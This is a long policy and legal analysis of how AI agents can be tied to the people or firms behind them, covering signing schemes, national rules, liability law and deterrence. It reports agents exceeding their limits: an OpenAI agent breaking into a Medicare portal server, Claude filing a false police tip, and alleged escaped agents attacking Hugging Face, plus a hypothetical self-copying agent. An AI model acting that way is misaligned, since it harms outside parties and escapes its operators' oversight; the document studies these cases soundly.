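Visa and Mastercard built their signed requests on Web Bot Auth, a more general proposal that the web infrastructure company Cloudflare published in May 2025. Websites have traditionally recognised bots by the name a program sends and the network address it connects from, but a program can send any name, and addresses can mislead too. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key and its agent signs each request with the matching private key.

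Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare describe how the company checks a request from an agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. It first looks for the signature and the key's identifier, and fetches the key from the card network's directory if it doesn't already have a copy. It confirms that the signature is within its period of validity, which is one hour in their sample request, and that nobody has recently used the same one-time value. It then checks the tag that marks the request as browsing or paying, puts together the exact text the agent should have signed, and verifies the signature against it.

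OpenAI has adopted the same signature standard for ChatGPT's agent, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in their review of agent risk management. A website that receives a signed request can be confident that OpenAI's agent sent it, but the signature doesn't identify which OpenAI customer asked for it. To find the customer, someone would have to give OpenAI the time and details of the request, and its logs might no longer contain a match. This search would still be much shorter than Shambaugh's, because it starts with a known company that keeps customer accounts.

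An agent that someone runs at home is harder to trace to a person. A private operator can create a key and publish it without giving a name, and the signature would show only that the same keyholder had sent a series of requests. A website can still block the key or let it build up a good record, but linking the key to a person requires someone to have checked who registered it. Visa and Mastercard add that check for agents in their own directories.

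Signing is optional, but websites can pressure operators to sign. Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule for shops that want agents' business. It would admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard and block most other automated traffic, which would add to complaints that Cloudflare and the card networks are becoming gatekeepers. Cloudflare sells this kind of filtering, so it benefits if signed traffic becomes the norm.

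### KYA-OS

Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) aims to identify the user as well. Vouched donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, in March 2026. It was then called MCP-I, after the Model Context Protocol. DIF renamed it because DIF members wanted to use it with other agent protocols too.

KYA-OS combines verifiable credentials with decentralised identifiers, addresses that lead to a public key without depending on one central registry. A merchant and an agent's principal should therefore be able to deal with each other without joining the same network. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) mentions early demonstrations in which merchants could verify which agent was buying, who the human buyer was, and whether the buyer had given permission.

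The specification has three levels of conformance. An operator can reach the first with the login tokens it already uses. The second requires decentralised identifiers, signed delegation credentials and support for revocation. The third adds records that nobody can alter, management of an agent's identity throughout its life, and support for KYA-OS on both sides of the transaction. A merchant would need to know an agent's level before relying on it, since a level 1 agent might offer little more assurance than an ordinary login. The specification, which DIF is still developing with its members, also leaves open whose credentials a merchant should accept.

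| Scheme | Whom it identifies | Who vouches | What the merchant or website sees | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user who approved, and the agent's key if the user was absent | The issuer of the user's credential, or a trusted agent provider | Signed approval for this basket | No |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The approved agent, and optionally the customer | Visa | The agent's signature, whether it is browsing or paying, and any details the customer agreed to share | No |
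| Mastercard Agent Pay | The registered agent, and the cardholder to those handling the payment | Mastercard and the card's issuer | The agent's signature and a temporary payment token, with purchase instructions in fuller versions | Only for using Mastercard's agentic tokens |
| Web Bot Auth alone | Usually the operator | The operator itself, unless someone vets the directory | Which key signed the request | No, though sites may block unsigned bots |
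| KYA-OS | The agent and its principal | Whichever issuers the relying party accepts | Depends on the level of conformance | No |

### Agents that arrive undeclared

All of these schemes need the agent to identify itself as an agent. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers from the consultancy Public Digital, warns that many agents will not. An agent that runs in a company's cloud browser can easily sign its requests. Other agents take over the user's own browser, work inside an app on her phone, or use permissions she has already given the operating system. A bank or council may then receive the same cookies, account name and device signals as it would from the customer herself.

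Web Bot Auth's signed requests show that an agent acted but usually not for whom. An ordinary browser session has the reverse problem, because the account identifies Ana but nothing shows that an agent was involved. If she later says that she never cancelled her insurance, the insurer can't tell whether she has forgotten, her agent misunderstood her, or a web page hijacked the agent. Software that looks for unnatural clicking might suggest automation but, as Loosemore points out, it cannot establish whether the customer gave permission.

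Operators may also have good reason not to declare their agents. Loosemore's briefing includes a flowchart for services that receive requests from agents, and its first check has the rule "No signature, no entry". A declared agent can fail this check, but an operator can avoid it entirely by passing the agent off as its user. Unless declaring an agent brings some advantage, such as access to shops that block other bots, honest operators will be worse off for using a signature.

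Loosemore proposes limits on important actions, whoever performs them. A service could cap how much a customer can spend at once, ask for fresh confirmation before an unusual or irreversible step, send a receipt, and provide a way to undo the result. For example, a council asked to send someone's benefits to a new bank account could first ask the claimant to confirm the request. These controls should work reasonably well against mistakes. They are weaker if the agent also controls the phone that receives the confirmation request, and they don't record which agent acted.

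Loosemore acknowledges that there is little evidence on the scale of the problem. Visits to American shops from generative-AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most came from people using AI for research before shopping for themselves. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were still behind those objections, and he did not find large numbers of autonomous agents. He also doubts whether methods used in payments will work for benefits, health and housing.

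### What China requires and what it recommends

Accounts disagree about how much of China's policy on agent identity is compulsory. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026. According to Bengio and colleagues, the document calls for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, its declared abilities and its compliance certificates. This could easily give the impression that registering an agent is now compulsory in China.

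The official descriptions are milder. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the central government published on its website, describes the Opinions as guidelines. It lists four areas of work: technical foundations and standards, safety, 19 uses the government wants to encourage, and support for the industry. It mentions no duty to register and no penalty for not registering. In Sinocism's translation, the Opinions open by stating that their purpose is to promote both standardised use and innovation.

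Policy opinions like these cannot create fines under Chinese law, which reserves that power for statutes and formal regulations. The call for a registration platform directs officials to build one, but punishing people who stayed off it would require a later regulation. Operators still have to obey existing law, including the cybersecurity law and the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content.

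The technical standard has a similar status. On 26 June the Standardization Administration of China announced the Agent Interconnection series, GB/Z 185-2026. The prefix GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, while GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the series as seven guiding documents. The labelling rules, by contrast, come with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025.

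Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, a report from China's Science and Technology Daily, gives the number of parts as eight but lists only seven subjects, which agrees with the official announcement: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools. The headline calls the documents "national standards", but the text describes them as guiding documents.

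Two of the seven parts matter most for binding. Bengio and colleagues describe the projects behind them as an attempt to create common rules for registering agents, issuing their credentials and authenticating them. The rules would give separate identifiers to an agent package and to each running instance of it, which avoids having to choose between identifying the software and identifying the copy. An instance's identifier leads to a principal only if the registry also records who started the instance, and the details Bengio and colleagues list for the planned registration platform cover the developer and the product but not the user. The separate Chinese system that He and colleagues describe is designed to tie each agent to a verified principal.

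Voluntary standards can still spread quickly when the state promotes them. Ma reports that the China Electronics Standardization Institute wrote the series with more than 30 companies and universities, including Huawei and Tsinghua, and that a first group of more than two dozen organisations began pilots in December 2025. Ma also reports that the May Opinions call for putting the interconnection standards into practice. A company that sells to Chinese ministries or state-owned firms may find even a guiding document hard to ignore.

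### Singapore, the United States and the European Union

Five days after the Opinions appeared, the University of Hong Kong's note *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasted China's "top-down" approach with Singapore's "bottom-up" one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations extend identity management to agents to track each one's behaviour and "establish who holds accountability for each agent". It is guidance for companies that deploy agents and does not set up a national register.

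Singapore also hosted the May 2026 scientific meeting that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers from American and Chinese AI companies. One of the document's ten principles for managing agents is "traceable identity", which calls for each agent to have a unique identifier that others can verify and time-limited credentials that list what it may do and that the agent cannot pass on. This is meant to let counterparties know whom they are dealing with, and to let investigators trace an action afterwards and stop an agent that malfunctions.

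The Consensus, a set of non-binding expert recommendations, assigns responsibilities more specifically than most official guidance. Agent developers should build the systems that issue credentials and carry proof of who authorised the agent. The companies that deploy agents should manage those credentials, and cloud platforms should tie them to a particular computing environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. Developers who substantially change the underlying model should signal the change so that the agent can be verified again. Organisations should also decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it.

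The documents that Bengio and colleagues cite only loosely support their view that governments are "increasingly converging" on agent identity. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on how identification, authentication and authorisation could apply to agents. Otsuka and colleagues found that the paper identified five areas for attention but gave no guidance on implementation. They also found no federal law on AI identity.

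The EU has legally binding rules on AI, but they don't address linking agents to their principals. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to explain the system's abilities and limits to the organisations that deploy it. Article 50 includes a duty to make people aware that they are dealing with an AI, but an airline could learn that a chatbot is artificial without learning whose it is. The EU's digital identity wallet might one day give Ana a strong root for signing delegation credentials, but as Otsuka and colleagues note, the EU designed it for citizens, not their agents.

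| Document | Legal force | Whom it would help identify |
|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions (May 2026) | Policy guidance | Mainly the developer and the product |
| China's GB/Z 185-2026 (June 2026) | Guiding technical documents | The agent package and the running instance |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (January 2026) | Voluntary guidance | The agent and whoever is accountable for it within an organisation |
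| Singapore Consensus (July 2026) | Expert recommendations | The agent and the party that authorised it |
| NIST's concept paper (2026) | None | The agent, with details still to come |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 50 | Binding | The AI system, but not its principal |

Some legal scholars have proposed compulsory registration of agents, but none of the documents in the table requires a private person to register an agent before using it. Someone could therefore run an unregistered agent like MJ Rathbun at home without breaching any of them.

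The differences still create work for companies that operate internationally. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent which meets the EU's transparency rules may break China's labelling rules. A company could comply with both by changing the agent's disclosures in each country, but a merchant elsewhere would then have to understand several kinds of credential.

### How many organisations use agent identities

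Figures on adoption come mostly from companies that sell security products. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues cited figures of 21.9% for organisations with separate agent identities and 45.6% for those with shared keys. Both figures appear to come from a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing the connections between programs and agents.

The survey results suggest that roughly four in five organisations had not yet given their agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues describe these organisations as using either shared keys or login details borrowed from human staff. They do not report the share using human logins. Subtracting the percentages for separate identities and shared keys from 100 leaves 32.5%, but this would be that share only if everyone had answered a single question with those three options. An organisation can also use shared keys for one agent and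 an employee's password for another.

An analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, also reported in the same paper, found 144 for every human identity. These include the accounts of ordinary scripts and servers as well as AI agents, so the ratio doesn't show how many agents companies run. But it suggests why administrators fall back on shared keys, since at that rate a company with 1,000 staff would have 144,000 such accounts to manage.

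Companies can now buy tools that give agents their own identities. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud issues an identity to each agent and ties it to the environment in which the agent runs, so a stolen credential is useless elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud offers a similar service. But Otsuka and colleagues found that products from different vendors used incompatible credentials and relied on different issuers. An agent with a valid identity inside its company may therefore still look anonymous to an outside merchant. This would help explain why Arkose Labs found so few verified agents on the web.

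## Liability: what a verified link proves in a legal dispute

Suppose a merchant accepts the printer sub-agent's credentials, ships the toner, is never paid and sues Marta's firm. The court has to decide whose agent placed the order (attribution), whether the agent had permission to place it (authority), and whether the firm must pay (liability). A credential is strong evidence of attribution and useful evidence of authority. Liability depends mostly on legal rules and on what people knew and did, which a credential does not record.

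A firm may owe nothing even when the credential correctly names it, for example if the harm was caused by a flaw in the model that nobody at the firm could have known about.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law sets out when one person's acts bind another. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked for, or what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. The agent has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct give an outsider good reason to believe that the agent may act. Either kind is enough to bind the principal to a contract the agent makes.

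A delegation credential bears on both. If the firm signed a credential for printer supplies of up to €800 an order, it can hardly deny having authorised an order for €750. The credential can also protect the firm. If the sub-agent orders €900 of toner and the seller ships it without checking the limit, the seller will struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the sub-agent had authority that the credential ruled out. The seller would have a better case if the firm had already paid for three €900 orders without complaint, because that would have suggested that the limit didn't matter.

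A limit that the seller cannot see, such as a €5,000 total budget that the firm keeps private, generally has no effect on a seller who had no reason to know of it. If the firm's sub-agents together exceed that budget, the firm will probably have to pay every seller whose order was within the visible limits. For the same reason, the firm is probably bound when a malicious web page has diverted a delivery, as long as the seller was honest and had no reason to be suspicious.

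Courts have to adapt these rules to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, comments that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the sub-agent's order is the firm's own order, as if the firm had sent it by fax. The firm could not argue that the sub-agent exceeded its authority, so the limits in the credential would matter only as a warning to the seller.

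*Law at the Speed of AI* cites Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 decision by a Canadian tribunal. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger needed no credential to prove whose chatbot it was, because he had found it on the airline's website. A merchant that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent doesn't have that kind of evidence of whose agent it is.

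### Contracts made by software

American law already accepts that software can make contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can void a contract merely because electronic agents formed it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain how to prove attribution, and a verified binding would be an obvious way to do so.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under the Model Law, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, which could well be a credential check, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

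The Model Law also bars a party from relying on an automated action if that party knew or ought to have known that the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it. If the sub-agent suddenly ordered 400 bottles of cleaning fluid for €780, the order would be within the credential's limits, but a seller that had only ever supplied the firm with toner might have reason to suspect a fault.

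Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), which concerned trades that programs had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at roughly 250 times the market price. Nobody disputed whose programs they were. Since a program has no beliefs, the court asked what its programmer had known or believed when he wrote it. He had not expected to profit from anyone's mistake, and the court held that the exchange had been wrong to cancel the trades.

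UNCITRAL's model law is a template for legislators and has no force in a country that has not enacted it. It also covers only contracts, so it would not help someone whom an agent has defamed or hacked.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI has no legal duties to breach, so a court would have to extend the rule before victims of AI agents could rely on it. Even with human staff, an employer is usually not liable for something an employee does entirely for private reasons.

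Negligent supervision applies to AI agents more easily because it concerns the principal's own carelessness in choosing, instructing or monitoring an agent. The claimant has to show what precautions the operator took and what harm it should have foreseen. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that operators can no longer claim the harm was unforeseeable. Courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, and many published incidents now show agents exceeding their instructions. On this view, the operator knowingly accepts the risk that an agent will behave unpredictably.

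Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. A court judging whether a product is defective may consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data they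 don't use for work, so a merchant can't use the directive to recover an unpaid invoice. Free software developed and supplied outside any business is also exempt, which may exclude many tools like the one that ran MJ Rathbun. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims over AI, so national law still governs those claims.

Under the directive, a distributor may become liable itself if an injured person asks who made or supplied a product and the distributor cannot name a responsible business in the EU within a month. Distributors therefore have reason to keep records of their suppliers. A legislature could apply a similar rule to websites that admit AI agents, making them liable for any agent whose operator they can't name.

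| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who may have to pay | What a credential adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual and apparent authority | Existing law, which courts apply to AI by analogy | The principal | Evidence of the agent's limits and of what the other side could see |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Final text from July 2024, with force only where a country enacts it | The person using the system | A possible agreed procedure for attribution |
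| Negligent supervision | Existing law | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | A defendant, but no proof of carelessness |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Developers, modifiers and users, if other law makes them liable | A defendant, who cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer, distributor or platform | Little, unless it also identifies the software's maker |

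### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, the operator was one of the world's best-known AI companies, and the public body concerned learned of its involvement almost three months later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first from emails and messages that the government tabled in Australia's parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get into non-public data at one health agency and turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, then read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence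 that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response when the government made the matter public on 24 September.

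The second incident took place on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form to suggest that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then searched their records and found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

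If both agents had signed their requests with a key traceable to their operator, as ChatGPT's public agent does, Services Australia's logs would have contained OpenAI's name from the first request. But the tabled timeline does not indicate that the agency noticed the breach before OpenAI's email, and a signature in a log helps only if someone reads the log or software raises an alarm. The signature could have been more useful once an investigation began. If it had also identified the individual agent, OpenAI could have gone straight to the relevant run instead of searching billions of runs.

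Binding would not have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the incident and Services Australia did not. A legal deadline for reporting such incidents would address that delay. A contact address in the credential would help only with messages to the operator, but here the delayed message came from the operator and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

An agent that breaks into servers might also send traffic without its signature. OpenAI could prevent this by having network equipment outside the agent's control sign all outgoing traffic, but an agent that found another route to the internet would bypass that equipment.

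In Philadelphia, a signed request would have let the police site reject the form or label it as coming from an AI. Officers could then have questioned Anthropic in July. They might still have had no legal claim, because false-reporting offences generally require that someone knew the report was false, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known a report existed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, that was partly because of the spam filter.

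California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, shows how much can still be disputed when everyone knows whose agents acted. It centres on an attack in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

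These are allegations, not findings. They concern what OpenAI knew, which safeguards it removed and what it told the public, none of which an agent credential would contain. The Attorney General also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Knowing the operator's name gave the state somebody to question, but not the records.

### Thin and thick identity

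Some legal scholars think that tracing agents to people will not be enough, however well it works. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who agrees to let an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out several cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they followed their instructions, and the logs show that an agent nobody recognises authorised the connection.

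Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean linking every AI action to a human principal, which is what binding provides. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into units that each have stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise a unit directly. A fine or loss of assets would work by making the unit's goals harder to achieve. The argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, only to adjust its behaviour when its incentives change.

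Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why thin identity falls short. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. More fundamentally, even a careful principal cannot predict or watch everything an agent does, since the point of delegating is to avoid having to. They compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. A legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would have no power over the employee, who could most easily have prevented the deaths.

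Penalising an AI directly works only if the penalty reaches the right one. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will accept the blame while Betty carries on, and only punishing both would work. Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair. The seventeen copies in the house might share one goal or compete with each other, and we could not tell which from their keys.

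### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Forming one would require disclosing the human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

An AI manager would hold the A-corp's master key and could issue limited tokens to other AIs, such as a token to spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own act. Marta's firm can sometimes escape a contract by showing that its sub-agent lacked authority, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor.

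The A-corp deals with thin identity by having named owners. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave a token with wide powers to an AI with different goals would risk losing everything, either to that AI or to a court that made the A-corp pay for the AI's misconduct.

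In one example, an AI assigned to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and a copy of it assigned to book a flight to Copenhagen asks for access. The first AI might let the copy compare taxi prices and give it more permissions only as it proved reliable. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The surviving A-corps would each pursue fairly consistent goals, without a regulator having to work out what those goals were.

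A national registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. It could also record what each key authorizes, such as trades in one class of asset, up to $10,000, until a given date. A merchant could check an agent's key and permissions there within milliseconds.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration beforehand. Some agents would lie about belonging to an A-corp. Money launderers and their customers both prefer secrecy, and a business that doesn't ask who it is dealing with can later say it didn't know. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require AIs to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only areas such as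 finance, healthcare and driving.

Nobody has set up an A-corp, so the case for it rests on theory and on comparisons with ordinary companies. Arbel and colleagues support the claim that AIs respond to legal penalties with an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the expected penalties change. But a model that reacts sensibly to a penalty described in a prompt may not behave the same way months into a complicated task. Weeding out badly run A-corps would also take time, and each one that failed could leave victims with unpaid claims.

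Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, as with other companies. Arbel and colleagues respond that courts can reach an owner's personal assets when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners would remain liable for wrongs they ordered. They also expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage people from creating one for every agent. But a New York case they cite suggests otherwise. In Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966), a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian injured by one of the cabs.

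### Keeping responsibility with people and firms

Many legal scholars would rather not give AIs a legal identity. Jack Balkin has argued that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm. Ian Ayres and Balkin describe AIs as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards of conduct. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), argue that technical and commercial systems already constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy them. Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be most useful to criminals.

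The disagreement is largely about how often an operator could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. In the Medicare case, OpenAI trained the model, chose to run it without the usual safeguards and controlled its connection to the internet, so penalising the agent as well would have achieved nothing more than penalising OpenAI alone. Thick identity is more useful for an agent that has run for months on behalf of an owner who barely remembers starting it.

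Even then, holding the owner liable may be worthwhile. Arbel and colleagues write that making a human pay for harm that was impracticable to prevent "supplies no deterrence". But an owner who cannot make an agent safer can still use it less or keep it away from risky tasks. The legal economist Steven Shavell made this argument for strict liability in general. The payment also compensates the victim, even if it doesn't change the owner's behaviour.

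Holding humans responsible for an AI agent's actions does not settle which humans are liable. Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) for dividing liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent. He doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make decisions too quickly for people to follow and for reasons people cannot interpret.

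Suppose Ana's agent buys her a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. The model's developer had failed to fix a known problem with dates, the travel company had removed a confirmation screen to speed up sales, and Ana had typed "next Friday" without saying which Friday she meant. The chain of signatures leads to Ana, because she authorised the purchase. To divide the loss, a court would also need to know which model the company used and how it had set up the agent. The agent-ID token that South and colleagues propose could carry some of this information, but doesn't have to.

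Courts can already spread liability across a supply chain. Under the EU directive, businesses liable for the same damage each owe the victim the full amount and settle their shares afterwards. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a US federal court let a job applicant pursue the claim that the company selling AI screening software was the employer's agent. Because the alleged agent was a company that could be sued and pay damages, the court did not have to decide the software's legal status.

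### Does less supervision mean less liability?

Dividing liability by control could reward operators for not supervising their agents, although it seems a natural approach because the party with the most control can usually prevent the most harm. Two firms might use identical purchasing agents, but one has an employee approve every order over €100 while the other lets its agent run unattended. If an agent defrauds a supplier, the first firm's records may show that an employee approved the fraudulent order. The second firm can say that it neither knew about the order nor had any practical way to stop it.

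Existing law answers part of this. Failing to supervise can be negligent in itself, and courts deciding whether someone is an employer generally look at the right to control the work, even if the employer never used it. AB 316 also stops the second firm from blaming the agent's autonomy in a California court. Proof is a harder problem, because a firm that supervises less also produces less evidence of what went wrong. Arbel and colleagues observe that everyone who makes or uses AIs has reason to want their actions to be hard to trace.

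*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register each AI system to one or more legal persons, and software would check the system's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it ran. Agents would have to be registered to take part in the economy, and organisations would admit only registered agents. An operator could then no longer make itself harder to find by being less attentive, because it would have accepted a link to the agent before the agent acted.

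Registration establishes who must answer a claim, but not how much they owe. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for whoever deploys an agent as an open question, and warns that imposing it without tools to manage and insure the risk would discourage people from using agents. Yet if the registered person pays only when careless, a firm that keeps no records still has an advantage in court. Legislators could instead presume that the registered person was at fault unless they produced evidence of proper supervision, so that good logs would serve as a defence. The Product Liability Directive already contains a similar presumption. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

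A condition on transacting also applies only where someone enforces it. AULA lists participants outside the framework among its limits, and OpenAI's agent was outside any such framework when it broke into the Medicare portal. The Philadelphia police could have required registration before accepting a tip from an AI, but Claude used a web form meant for the public, so the site would first have had to detect that the sender wasn't human.

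## Deterrence: when identification changes what operators do

A judgment against Marta's firm would compensate the toner seller after the loss. Binding might also prevent losses, if operators behave better once they know others can trace their agents. Whether they do depends on what they could gain by misbehaving, how likely they are to get caught, and how much they have to lose.

### The offender's calculation

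Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. For an operator who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, an offence pays if

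g > p × s

where g is the gain, p is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the operator, and s is the sanction.

The formula seems to offer a cheap way to deter people. A 1% chance of losing €1 million costs as much on average as the certainty of losing €10,000, so a government could employ few investigators and impose enormous fines. But most people don't have €1 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. If w stands for the assets a court can reach, the expected sanction is therefore

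p × min(s, w)

Binding is a way to raise p. Let p₀ be the chance of punishment for an operator whose agents lead to nobody, and p₁ the chance for one whose agents are bound to it. An operator can also hide behind a straw principal, at a price c. It will choose whichever of these costs less:

- Bound: p₁ × min(s, w)
- Hidden: c + p₀ × min(s, w)

Binding deters the operator only if both amounts are greater than g.

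Suppose a fraud earns €500, the penalty is €10,000, and a straw principal costs €50. The chance of punishment is 1% for an unbound operator and 20% for a bound one. These numbers are invented to show how these factors interact, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Operator | Assets | Expected cost | Does the fraud pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbound | €10,000 | 0.01 × €10,000 = €100 | Yes |
| Bound | €10,000 | 0.2 × €10,000 = €2,000 | No |
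| Hidden behind a straw | €10,000 | €50 + €100 = €150 | Yes |
| Bound | €1,000 | 0.2 × €1,000 = €200 | Yes |

Binding makes the fraud twenty times as costly for an operator that has assets and uses its own name. The same operator can avoid nearly all of that cost by paying €50 for a straw principal. A straw would have to cost more than €400 for the price to deter the fraud.

An offender can also spread the price of a straw over many agents. If one straw covers 100 agents and each commits a €500 fraud, it costs 50 cents per agent. The expected cost per fraud is then at most €100.50, almost the same as without binding. The straw would have to cost at least €40,000 to deter this offender.

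It may be easier to get information from straws than to make them expensive. If paid straws led investigators to the real operator often enough to raise p₀ from 1% to 5%, a single fraud behind a €50 straw would cost the operator €550 on average and no longer be profitable. Investigators could rarely trace operators this way through stolen identities.

### Operators who can't be found and operators who can't pay

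*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) separates two problems that economists had often treated as one. Some defendants "disappear" and never come to court, which reduces expected damages by a percentage. Others come to court but are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot pay, which caps expected damages.

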